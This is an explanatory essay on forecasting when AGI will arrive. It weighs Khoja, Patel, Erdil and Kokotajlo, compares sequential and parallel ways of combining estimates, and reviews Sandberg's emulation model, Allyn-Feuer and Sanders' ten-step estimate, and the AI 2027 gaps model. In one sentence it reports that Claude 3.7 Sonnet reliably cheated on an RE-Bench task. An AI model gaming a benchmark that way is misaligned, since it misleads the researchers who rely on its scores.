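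Khoja and Hiscott's case on physical intuition is weaker. Yann LeCun and other researchers argue that understanding how the physical world behaves may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, so ordinary engineering might be enough. If LeCun is right, their count of breakthroughs rises from one to two.

They don't think continual learning needs a paradigm shift, partly because the leading companies now put a lot of money and attention into it. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named memory as a key missing ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said many ideas close to existing ones might work, such as updating a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) while it is in use. Both men run companies trying to build continual learning, so Armstrong and Sotala's warning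 about people close to a project applies to them.

How big a breakthrough is and how long it takes to find are also separate questions. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, but its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was already known. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a whole field overlooked a fairly accessible idea for two years. It is reasonable to guess that solving continual learning would change about as much as the first reasoning models did, but that doesn't estimate how long the solution will take to find.

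Khoja gives a 50% chance that a system will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. No system can score that high without long-term memory storage, which still needs a breakthrough, so he must think that breakthrough alone has at least a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. His forecast implies that, in any year when no system has yet reached the score, the chance of one doing so is about 20% from October 2025 to the end of 2028 and about 37% in 2029 and 2030.

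We would expect the chance of success to rise each year in engineering, where the work gets visibly closer to completion. But when the missing component is an unknown idea, another year without success is usually no reason to raise the odds for the next. Some of the increase must come from the other gaps, which engineers need time to close. Even so, Khoja seems to treat the breakthrough almost as a scheduled project. The forecast also takes the form "we just need X", which the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distrusts.

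Khoja has since repeated the forecast. When AI Frontiers, which published the essay in October 2025, shared it again, he added a note saying that "the latest batch of models" had made him more confident. The note has no date and doesn't name the models, so it can't count as a response to any particular result, such as GPT-6 Astra's.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Khoja and Hiscott were answering Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had just said on Patel's podcast that AGI was about a decade away. Karpathy complained of "over-predictions in the industry". A decade from October 2025 is 2035, seven years after Khoja's median. Some of that difference may come from how they define AGI, because Khoja and Hiscott don't claim to be forecasting the same thing as Karpathy. The two forecasts also overlap, since Khoja gives a 20% chance that his target won't be reached until after 2030.

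In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He still expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Erdil's later date comes mainly from his doubt about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data more efficiently, which produces better AI that finds further improvements, until something like ten years of progress has happened in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20% chance of this in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 forecast, puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated by the end of 2027. After that, he expects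 weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly.

So the two disagree more about how fast the search for the missing abilities will go than about which abilities are missing. Without the loop, the pace of discovery is roughly limited to what people can manage with their tools.

In an earlier podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also argued that the Industrial Revolution involved more than an increase in horsepower. Farming, transport, law, finance and the growth of cities all changed at about the same time, and each change made the others more useful. They argued that very smart AI would similarly be one part of a larger transition. This is a good reason to expect the economy to change later than the technology does. It has much less bearing on Khoja's forecast, because a company could release a model with an AGI score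 of 95% before any of the other changes in that transition took place.

The sceptic who listed the six unsolved research problems goes further and refuses to give a date, arguing that extending a trend is worthless without a theory of what causes it, and that the trend is ambiguous anyway. Someone who vaguely senses that AI is improving quickly will conclude that AGI is near, while someone who sees almost no progress on the six problems could conclude that it is centuries away. The sceptic rejects both conclusions, holding that AGI is "very unlikely" within five to ten years and that beyond that nobody can say whether it is 30 years away or 120.

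That position is hard to hold consistently. If basic research gives no basis for a date, it also gives no basis for calling the next decade very unlikely. The sceptic is estimating that the rate of progress on the six problems is slow, and later results can prove that estimate wrong. Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion, that ignorance about an insight calls for a much wider interval, is easier to defend. Such an interval still includes some early dates.

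The sceptic also dismisses the idea that AI could help invent AGI because people would first have to invent an AI that can invent things. That is true, but they may already have done so. In autumn 2026, an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Results like that changed Patel's mind.

### From continual learning to automated research

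In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was the main thing holding AI back. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short, language-only tasks. A human editor might start out no better but would improve, while the models did not.

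Patel compared using language models to teaching the saxophone through written notes, a method by which no student would learn to play, however good the notes became. A student tries to play once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without having practised.

He granted that a model learns within a session. After he rewrote its bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones became useful, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Saving a summary helped only partly. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out, because the summary left out the reason for it.

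He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work. He had no trend to extrapolate to that date, because he could see no obvious way to add such learning to existing models. He argued instead that seven years is a long time in this field, since seven years earlier OpenAI had only just released GPT-1. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, because developers can't keep quadrupling their computing power every year. Someone who accepts that should expect continual learning to arrive either fairly soon or after a long wait.

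Two replies questioned the essay's date in different ways. In one, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that anything fundamental was missing. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning a lot from each example, but they are improving at both. If Greenblatt is right, the harder half of continual learning is a matter of steady, incremental work, and a forecaster could measure its progress and extend the trend.

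Greenblatt also estimated how much experience a model could gain if it learned as efficiently as a person. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, and developers would soon be running training jobs of 10^27, so one job could fit more than 3,000 lifetimes. He concluded that AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do.

The other reply came from a co-author of AI 2027, who agreed with most of the essay but put the 50% date at the end of 2028. The co-author based this date on faster research, not on how hard the problem is. Once AI writes code better than the best engineers, the co-author argued, research will speed up, and an idea that seems likely to come in 2032 will arrive years earlier. The first version might be crude, with developers retraining a model every week, and later every day, on the work it had just done.

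By November 2026, Patel had accepted much the same argument. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or beat the best experts in every field by 2030. The new target is also more demanding than the earlier bet on 2032, which required only ordinary human learning.

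Patel's two main reasons are the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic and the progress of models in mathematics. Models failed at four-digit addition in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks AI research depends even less on such abilities, because a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model, whatever the theory behind it. He gives the example of the transformer, which he thinks could have been found sooner through persistence and a wide knowledge of related ideas.

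In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he argues that AI only has to become very good at one narrow job, machine learning research. It would then make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, which took about six years, and the missing abilities would come with that progress. He has shortened his estimate of how long continual learning will take without any new evidence about that ability.

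Other people shortened their forecasts in the same weeks, but *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many of them as reacting to one METR report. If so, their revisions are not independent evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction, though some go too far, and that most of the evidence had been available for months.

### Can a machine search for the missing idea?

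Armstrong and Sotala chose famous open problems in mathematics as their examples of insight, and AI has now solved at least one such problem. This is strong evidence against the common assumption that machines will speed up routine work and leave the ideas to people. It supports Patel's view more than any measurement of how quickly agents write code does.

But mathematical problems are stated exactly, and checking a proof is easier than finding one. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel online, argues that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into something a system can measure and improve on without cheating. Patel answers with measures that don't depend on any particular method, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that learning methods tend to be general,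 since researchers designed the transformer for translation and it also works for images.

Patel's answer is fairly convincing for the early stages of the search. Testing a learning method on a new game takes hours, so an AI researcher could try thousands of methods and keep the best. His answer is less convincing for the ability he wanted in 2025, that of an editor who after six months understands what works for his audience. If each test takes a week, a laboratory can run 52 rounds of improvement a year, each building on the last, but it can run only two if each test takes six months. More agents can run more tests in parallel, but they can't shorten each test. A lot therefore depends on whether methods that succeed in short tests also succeed in long jobs, and nobody has shown yet that they do.

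Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects a different bottleneck, which is good ideas. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering large computer clusters. This will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature", and good ideas will become more valuable as execution gets easier. If he is right, AI will shorten the time needed for every row of a component table except the longest, which depends on new ideas.

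The invented forecast gave continual learning a median of six years and an 80% interval of 2 to 18. That single range does not distinguish between the view of Greenblatt, who thinks continual learning is a matter of steady improvement, and that of people who think an idea is missing. Suppose the forecaster makes a separate estimate for each view. If steady improvement is enough, the median is two years, with an 80% interval of 1 to 4. If an unknown idea is needed, the median is 15 years, with an interval of 4 to 56. If the two views are equally likely to be right, the combined median is four years and the interval runs from about 15 months to 36 years.

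Four years is an odd answer, because the work is unlikely to finish around then under either account. The chance that it is finished by then is 90% under the first and only 10% under the second. The median also depends heavily on the odds given to each account. A forecaster who is 70% confident that steady work is enough gets a median of 2.6 years, while one who is 30% confident gets 8.4.

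## How do separate estimates combine into one date?

Even a forecaster with a good estimate for every component has no date until they decide how the work fits together. If a laboratory has to finish each component before it can start the next, the times add up. If separate teams can build everything at once, the date depends on whichever team finishes last. With *T*₁ to *T*ₙ as the times that *n* components need:

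- in sequence, total time = *T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ
- in parallel, total time = the longest of *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

The longest time is under *t* years only if all the others are too. So if the delays are unrelated, the chance that parallel work finishes within *t* years is the product of the separate chances:

P(all ready by *t*) = P(*T*₁ ≤ *t*) × P(*T*₂ ≤ *t*) × … × P(*T*ₙ ≤ *t*)

### Four components, then eight

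Suppose general AI needs four more components, each taking three years on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution. Under this distribution, a team's chance of succeeding in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been trying, which suits the search for an unknown idea. The chance that a given component is ready within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/3).

The four components take an average of 4 × 3 = 12 years if they are developed in sequence, and 6.25 years if four teams work in parallel. In the parallel case, the average wait for the next success is 3 years divided by the number of teams still working. The first success therefore takes 3/4 of a year, the second another 3/3 years, the third another 3/2, and the last another 3, which is almost half the total.

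Doubling the list from four components to eight doubles the average time to finish, to 24 years, if they are developed in sequence, but adds less than two years if they are developed in parallel. The chance of finishing early in parallel falls much more sharply. Each component has an 81% chance of being ready within five years, so the chance that all of them are ready by then is 43% for four components (0.81⁴) and 19% for eight (0.81⁸).

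| | Four components | Eight components |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in sequence | 12 years | 24 years |
| Average time in parallel | 6.25 years | 8.2 years |
| Chance of finishing within 5 years, in sequence | 9% | 0.03% |
| Chance of finishing within 5 years, in parallel | 43% | 19% |

The length of the list therefore matters most for near dates. Forecasters can also mislead themselves by splitting one component into two, which makes the forecast later if they give both halves the original three-year estimate and treat them as unrelated. Anyone who gave each domain of the AGI score its own row would make this mistake with images and sound.

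### Why medians don't add up

The average times for components built in sequence always add up to the average total time, but the medians that forecasters usually publish do not add this way. Suppose four unrelated components each take an exponentially distributed time with an average of three years. The median for each is only 2.1 years, because a few very long delays pull the average up. The four medians add up to 8.3 years, but the true median for the whole sequence is 11 years, and the chance of finishing within 8.3 years is only 30%. If one component runs ten years late, no other component can finish early enough to make up for it.

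For the invented research assistant, adding the medians of two, four and six years gave twelve years, or 2039. The true median for completing the three components in sequence is about 13.3 years, or spring 2040, and the chance of finishing within twelve years is about 41%. The error is small because there are only three estimates and two of them are fairly narrow.

The order of work matters more. If teams work on all three components at once, the median date is early 2034. If nobody can train a system to run month-long projects until continual learning exists, while work on visual reasoning goes on separately, the median is late 2037. The date moves by almost four years even though the three estimates stay the same. Real projects probably do some of the work in parallel and some in sequence, so a list of components should also show which ones depend on others. The AI 2027 forecast adds up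 the time needed to close each gap, which treats the gaps as sequential.

### When delays have a common cause

A shortage of chips would delay every component, and better AI research assistants would speed them all up. If the components are built one after another, such links between their delays leave the average total at 12 years but widen the spread. If all four delays rise and fall together perfectly, the chance of finishing within five years increases from 9% to 34%, and the chance of taking more than 24 years increases from 4% to 14%. The medians add only in this case, to 8.3 years, so adding medians is in effect assuming that the delays are perfectly linked.

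If the components are developed in parallel and their arrival times are perfectly correlated, a longer list doesn't delay the final date. All the components arrive together, after three years on average, and the chance of having them all within five years is 81% whether there are four or forty.

Real links between components are weaker than that. Suppose the whole field moves at one pace, which is equally likely to average 1.5 or 4.5 years per component. Each component then has an 82% chance of being ready within five years. A forecaster who multiplies those chances gets a 45% chance that all four components on a list are ready by then, or 20% for a list of eight. The correct figures are 53% and 39%. Ignoring the shared pace therefore makes the estimate modestly too low for a short list and seriously too low for a long one.

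### Waiting for the last ingredient

The model of whole brain emulation with a median date of 2064 uses the parallel rule. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer draw random values for everything he was unsure of, work out the date, and repeat this 100,000 times. Each run goes like this:

1. Choose how detailed the simulated brain must be, and so how much computing it needs.
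2. Choose a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. Together these give the year when the project can afford the hardware.
3. Choose a year within the next thirty for serious research on scanning to begin.
4. Choose how long scanning takes from then, typically about ten years, and how long it takes neuroscientists to turn a scan into a working model, which has a much wider spread.
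5. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Half the successful runs finish between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% finish before 2040. Those figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computing never becomes cheap enough. If those runs count as failures, the year by which half of all runs have succeeded falls between 2064 and 2080.

Hardware arrives last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These shares help show which estimate is worth improving, since even if scanning became instantaneous tomorrow, the date would change in only 8% of cases. Which component arrives last also affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, so everyone can see what is coming. If it is neuroscience, success could come suddenly after years in which the field seemed stuck.

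The ingredients aren't quite independent, because scanning and neuroscience have the same starting year, so a late start delays both.

The result depends heavily on how Sandberg extends the trend in the price of computing. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson complained that an earlier version had the price falling to a permanent floor, which it would approach by about 2040. The later version includes a run without a floor.

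| How the price of computing falls | Median date | Last to arrive | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off (main version) | 2064 | Hardware, 56% | 20% |
| Levels off (older price data) | 2059 | Neuroscience, 51% | 51% |
| Falls at a constant rate for ever | 2115 | Usually hardware | None from lack of computing |

Removing the floor delays the median, although it should bring it forward, because the constant rate follows the slow long-term trend in prices and misses the faster fall after 2000. Changing the shape of one curve therefore moves the median by 51 years, and swapping one set of historical prices for another changes which ingredient is usually the bottleneck. Sandberg acknowledges that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Its advantage is that anyone can replace a guess and run it again.

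### Ten steps to 0.4%

Another way to combine estimates is to fix a date and ask how likely success is by then. If success needs steps A, B and C, then

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This rule holds even if the steps are linked, provided that each chance really does assume success in the earlier steps.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the rule in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They were forecasting AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour.

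| Step | Chance by 2043, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too much delay | 70% | 0.74% |
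| AI itself doesn't cause too much delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest probability, 16%, comes largely from a very high estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, about 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. Ryan Greenblatt's figure for a human lifetime of learning, 3 × 10^23 operations, works out at roughly 3 × 10^14 a second over thirty years, which is at least 300,000 times lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that an estimate 10 to 100 times lower than theirs would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. But the combined probability would still be under 1%, and would reach only 2.5% if this step were certain, because the low result comes more from the number of steps multiplied together than from any one estimate.

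The 40% for fast learning reflects a worry that some skills require slow practice in the real world. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, but to learn to teach swimming it would have to work with actual children. Sanders points out that self-driving cars are taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. An AGI invented in 2038 would also have only five years left to learn everything else.

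The estimated probability is much higher for later dates. Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053, "without much thought", and the paper gives 41% by 2100. He expects progress towards the target to follow an S-shaped curve, with very little chance of success in the first twenty years and much more in the next few decades.

### Is the chain too long?

Ten probabilities with a geometric mean of 58% (the single figure that would give the same product) multiply to 0.4%. That mean would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low, so they ask whether their list of steps is fair.

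Yudkowsky had already named this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. By the time Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

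Yudkowsky sees three mistakes in such estimates. People forget to assume the earlier steps succeeded, or don't adjust their estimates enough when they do. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps to the list always makes the product smaller.

The first mistake is easier to see in the example of a field with one common pace. Each of the eight components has an 82% chance of being ready within five years. But if seven are ready in time, the pace is almost certainly fast, and the eighth has a 94% chance. Somebody who only imagines those seven successes will find it hard to give an estimate that high, because none of them has happened yet.

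But one failed election forecast isn't much evidence against a method. Yudkowsky had also cited, as an especially bad case, the programmer Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success in the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

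Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided the first two mistakes. Their steps don't depend on any particular design for AGI. For chips and power, they estimated 46% by assuming a world on course for AGI, where companies build factories far faster than they do today, and they would have gone much lower otherwise. They also raised their estimates of some risks, such as war and engineered pandemics, for the same reason.

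This answers the charge that they forgot to link the steps, but it doesn't show that they linked them enough. They probably didn't link their 70% for war closely enough to the fifth step, which requires production to have grown massively. Much of the danger comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where manufacturers now make most of the advanced chips. If production has grown that much, more of it will probably be elsewhere, and a war over Taiwan would do less damage. When a critic raised this, one of the two agreed that they might have relied too much on where production is today.

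### Hurdles that can make up for one another

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects that most of the ten steps aren't hurdles and says, "These are factors you should be adding up." Suppose an AI system must become 10,000 times cheaper to run, and the median forecast is a hundredfold gain from software and another hundredfold from hardware. If each gain has to reach a hundredfold by itself, the chance of success is 50% × 50%, or 25%. But a thousandfold gain in software makes up for a tenfold gain in hardware, so only the combined gain matters. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined gain has a 50% chance of reaching 10,000. With five such factors, multiplying their separate chances gives 3%, but the right answer is still 50%.

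He made a similar point about how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use evidence. They treat slow progress on self-driving cars as a sign that the algorithms are missing, that computers are too weak, and that learning from the real world is slow. Any one of these problems would explain the slow progress, so it can't count as full evidence against each of the three steps.

They replied that the third step does allow for such trade-offs, since it averages over a wide range of possible computing needs, and Christiano withdrew part of his criticism of that step. They also explained that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace. They think that if AGI arrives by then, it will probably arrive so close to the deadline that even a short delay would make it late.

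But if the last five steps are really sources of delay, the list should also include things that save time. Another critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes key discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. If each has a 5% chance of making an otherwise late project finish by 2043, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. With 1% each, it is still about 3%. One of the paper's two authors accepted that it hadn't assigned these possibilities their own probabilities, and that doing so was reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

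The 5% figures are no better supported than the ones they correct. A list of helpful surprises can overstate the chance of AGI as easily as a list of obstacles can understate it, since twenty independent surprises at 5% each would give a 64% chance of success by themselves. It would be better to estimate the delays and savings in years, adjust a projected date by them, and calculate the chance of AGI by 2043. A war would then count as a delay of a few years instead of an event that either prevents AGI or doesn't.

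The two sides agreed that they differ mainly on how much AI will speed up its own development. Christiano expects AI to automate research well before it can do every physical job, and automated research would make robots, chips and better algorithms arrive sooner. Sanders expects a smaller effect. He argues that if AI research depends equally on labour and on capital such as chips, making the labour four times as productive may not change much. Under the standard economic formula for equal shares, that fourfold increase doubles output.

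A doubling in the rate of progress matters a great deal if it comes early. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate in October 2026, seventeen years before the deadline. A speedup like that affects several steps at once, and the combined probability is very sensitive to such changes. Halving the chance of failure at each of the ten steps would raise the total from 0.4% to 12%.

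## How did the AI 2027 forecast add up its gaps, and how has it fared?

Christiano and Sanders disagreed mainly about how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI 2027 forecast includes that speed-up in its calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027 in April 2025 as a story about the near future, in which an AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published a calculation supporting that date in *Timelines Forecast*, with estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

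AI 2027 forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, which is an earlier milestone than AGI. By its definition, a company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. A system could meet this definition without being able to follow a film, and none of the forecast's gaps covers vision, hearing or continual learning.

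Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one extends METR's time horizon to a length they think a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put more weight on the other, "benchmarks and gaps", because it estimates each difference between benchmark tasks and real work separately. This second model starts from the date when AI masters a benchmark called RE-Bench and adds the time needed to close seven gaps.

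### Mastering RE-Bench

METR built RE-Bench from seven machine learning problems like those that engineers at AI companies work on, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025, the best AI system scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one.

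Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. They think the best person would average roughly that score. They left out two of the seven tasks, one because a model could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% interval for saturation ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch used a much wider one, from September 2025 to January 2031, with a median near the end of 2026.

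The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, read the model's code and found that the simulation never uses the fitted curve, only the forecasters' own intervals. Titotal also fitted the curve without the assumed ceiling, and it levelled off close to the score that AI had already reached. The forecasters replied that such a low ceiling makes no sense when the reference solutions score 1. They are right, but this means that the data did little to determine the ceiling, and that the saturation date is the forecasters' judgement, informed by the curve.

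### Seven gaps, one after another

The gaps are differences between doing well on RE-Bench and doing the coding at an AI company. The table gives each forecaster's median, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The FutureSearch column combines two people's estimates.

| Gap | What the system must now also do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long software projects 80% of the time, given clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
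| Engineering complexity | Work with files totalling 500,000 lines of code, up from 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects whose code interacts | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
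| Other task difficulty gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Simple sum** | | **43** | **33** | **75** |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the system can't reach them out of order and the times can be added. Adding them works only if each number is the *extra* time needed after the earlier gaps have closed. Lifland adds only 1.4 months for parallel projects because he thinks a system that can already finish month-long projects in huge codebases will have most of the necessary skills.

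The time-horizon row is based on the most data. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that a system which saturates RE-Bench can do tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability (the midpoint of Lifland's range). The target is nominally a month of work, but the range they enter has a midpoint of 89 hours, a little over half a working month. Going from 2.7 to 89 hours takes five doublings, or 15 months at their median of three months per doubling, which is close to the published 16 and 18 months.

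The three estimates for this row differ by about five months. For the other six rows combined, Jurkovic estimates 17 months, Lifland 25 and FutureSearch 62. Only about a sixth of the 45-month difference between the lowest and highest totals comes from cost and speed, for which they had data on falling AI prices. The forecasters therefore disagree mostly about gaps on which they had little or no data.

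Lifland's estimate for feedback loops shows how the forecasters sized such gaps. RE-Bench lets an AI system check its score as it works, which real projects rarely allow. He guessed that AI would need 1 to 18 more months of progress to do as well without repeated scored attempts. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because vague tasks are harder still, and then by 10 to 50%, because progress toward earlier milestones would already have closed much of the gap. He asked a language model, o3-mini, to combine the three ranges, and used its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right to him.

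In December 2025 Lifland added a note that his reasoning about cost and speed was mistaken. He should have worked out how long developers would take to get 27,000 times as much parallel labour from the same computing budget. Two datasets on falling AI costs would then have given estimates of about 9 and 22 months, instead of the 6.9 months in the table.

### Ranges and correlation

The forecasters gave every gap a median and an 80% interval. The model treats each gap's size, except for the time-horizon gap, as lognormally distributed (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), so the median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. For example, Lifland's interval for feedback loops is 0.8 to 45 months, so the median is the square root of 0.8 × 45, or 6 months.

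FutureSearch's published medians don't follow this rule. Its interval for feedback loops, 1.7 to 58 months, has a geometric mean of 9.9 months, but the median in the table is 18.3. If the simulation drew its values from the intervals, as the write-up describes, the gaps it used totaled about 16 months less than FutureSearch's published medians.

A team that finds one gap hard to close will probably find the others hard too, so the model assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the median total would equal the sum of their medians. At a correlation of 0.7, treating all seven of Lifland's gaps as lognormal gives a median total of roughly 53 months, ten more than that sum.

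### The row for the unknown

The last row, "other task difficulty gaps", allows for gaps the forecasters hadn't thought of. It makes up 9% of Jurkovic's sum, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic published reasoning for their numbers.

FutureSearch gave reasoning for the seventh row of the table, but the text is a copy of its reasoning for feedback loops, the third row. Both entries discuss how often agents consult RE-Bench's scoring function and whether they could remember what dozens of stakeholders want. Both also refer to "the previous two milestones", which fits the third row but not the seventh. This looks like an editing slip, and it leaves the largest of the three allowances, 14.7 months, without its own explanation.

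The row for unknown gaps is also only part of the forecasters' allowance for the unknown. After running the model, each forecaster adjusted the date for things outside it, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland moved his median from December 2028 to 2030, adding at least a year, whereas the row added less than six months. He later said he made the adjustment partly because the model might contain mistakes he didn't know about, and that he was glad he did.

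### How the months became dates

The months in the table assume the pace of 2024, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up AI research. They therefore multiplied the speed of progress in algorithms by a factor that starts slightly above 1, where 1 means no help from AI, and grows as the gaps close. By the time a superhuman coder exists, Lifland's median multiplier is 8.5 (80% interval 2.5 to 40) and Jurkovic's is 5.5 (2 to 20).

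AI 2027 applied this boost to only half of AI progress, because it attributed the other half to growth in computing power. It also assumed that computing power would grow half as fast from 2029, when investment would become harder to increase. Finally, it subtracted a few weeks or months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

| Superhuman coder: median (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
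|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Adjusted for outside factors, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (2026 to 2095) | Not revised | Not revised |

The assumed speed-up has a large effect on the forecast. Adding 43 months to the end of 2026 gives mid-2030, a year and a half after Lifland's April median. In titotal's simulations, removing the speed-up made Lifland's median about four years later.

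The story's date of 2027 is earlier than most of these medians. Lifland and Jurkovic justify it as one of the most likely single years. When a distribution has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. In Lifland's May version, for instance, 2027 and 2028 are about tied as the most likely years, but the median is 2030.

### The May revision and the nine-month bug

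In May 2025 Lifland moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly in response to suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. Two of the changes he made affected the first gap, because they concerned how time horizons grow, but they shifted the median by only about a month each, one earlier and one later. None of the listed changes affected the other six gaps.

The largest change, which added eight months to the forecast, was to account for diminishing returns differently. In the original model, AI help that doubled the pace of research would permanently double the pace of software progress. In the new version, each doubling of the total research effort so far produces the same amount of progress, so research effort has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Slower growth in the number of researchers added four months, and slower growth in computing power added two. Some smaller changes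 moved the date earlier.

Titotal then found an error in how the multiplier grows. Lifland meant to interpolate the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus one. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the gain goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the gain should be the geometric mean, 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and got 3.06. Since only half of progress gets the boost, simulated AI progress at the halfway point was twice the 2024 pace instead of the 1.4 times Lifland intended.

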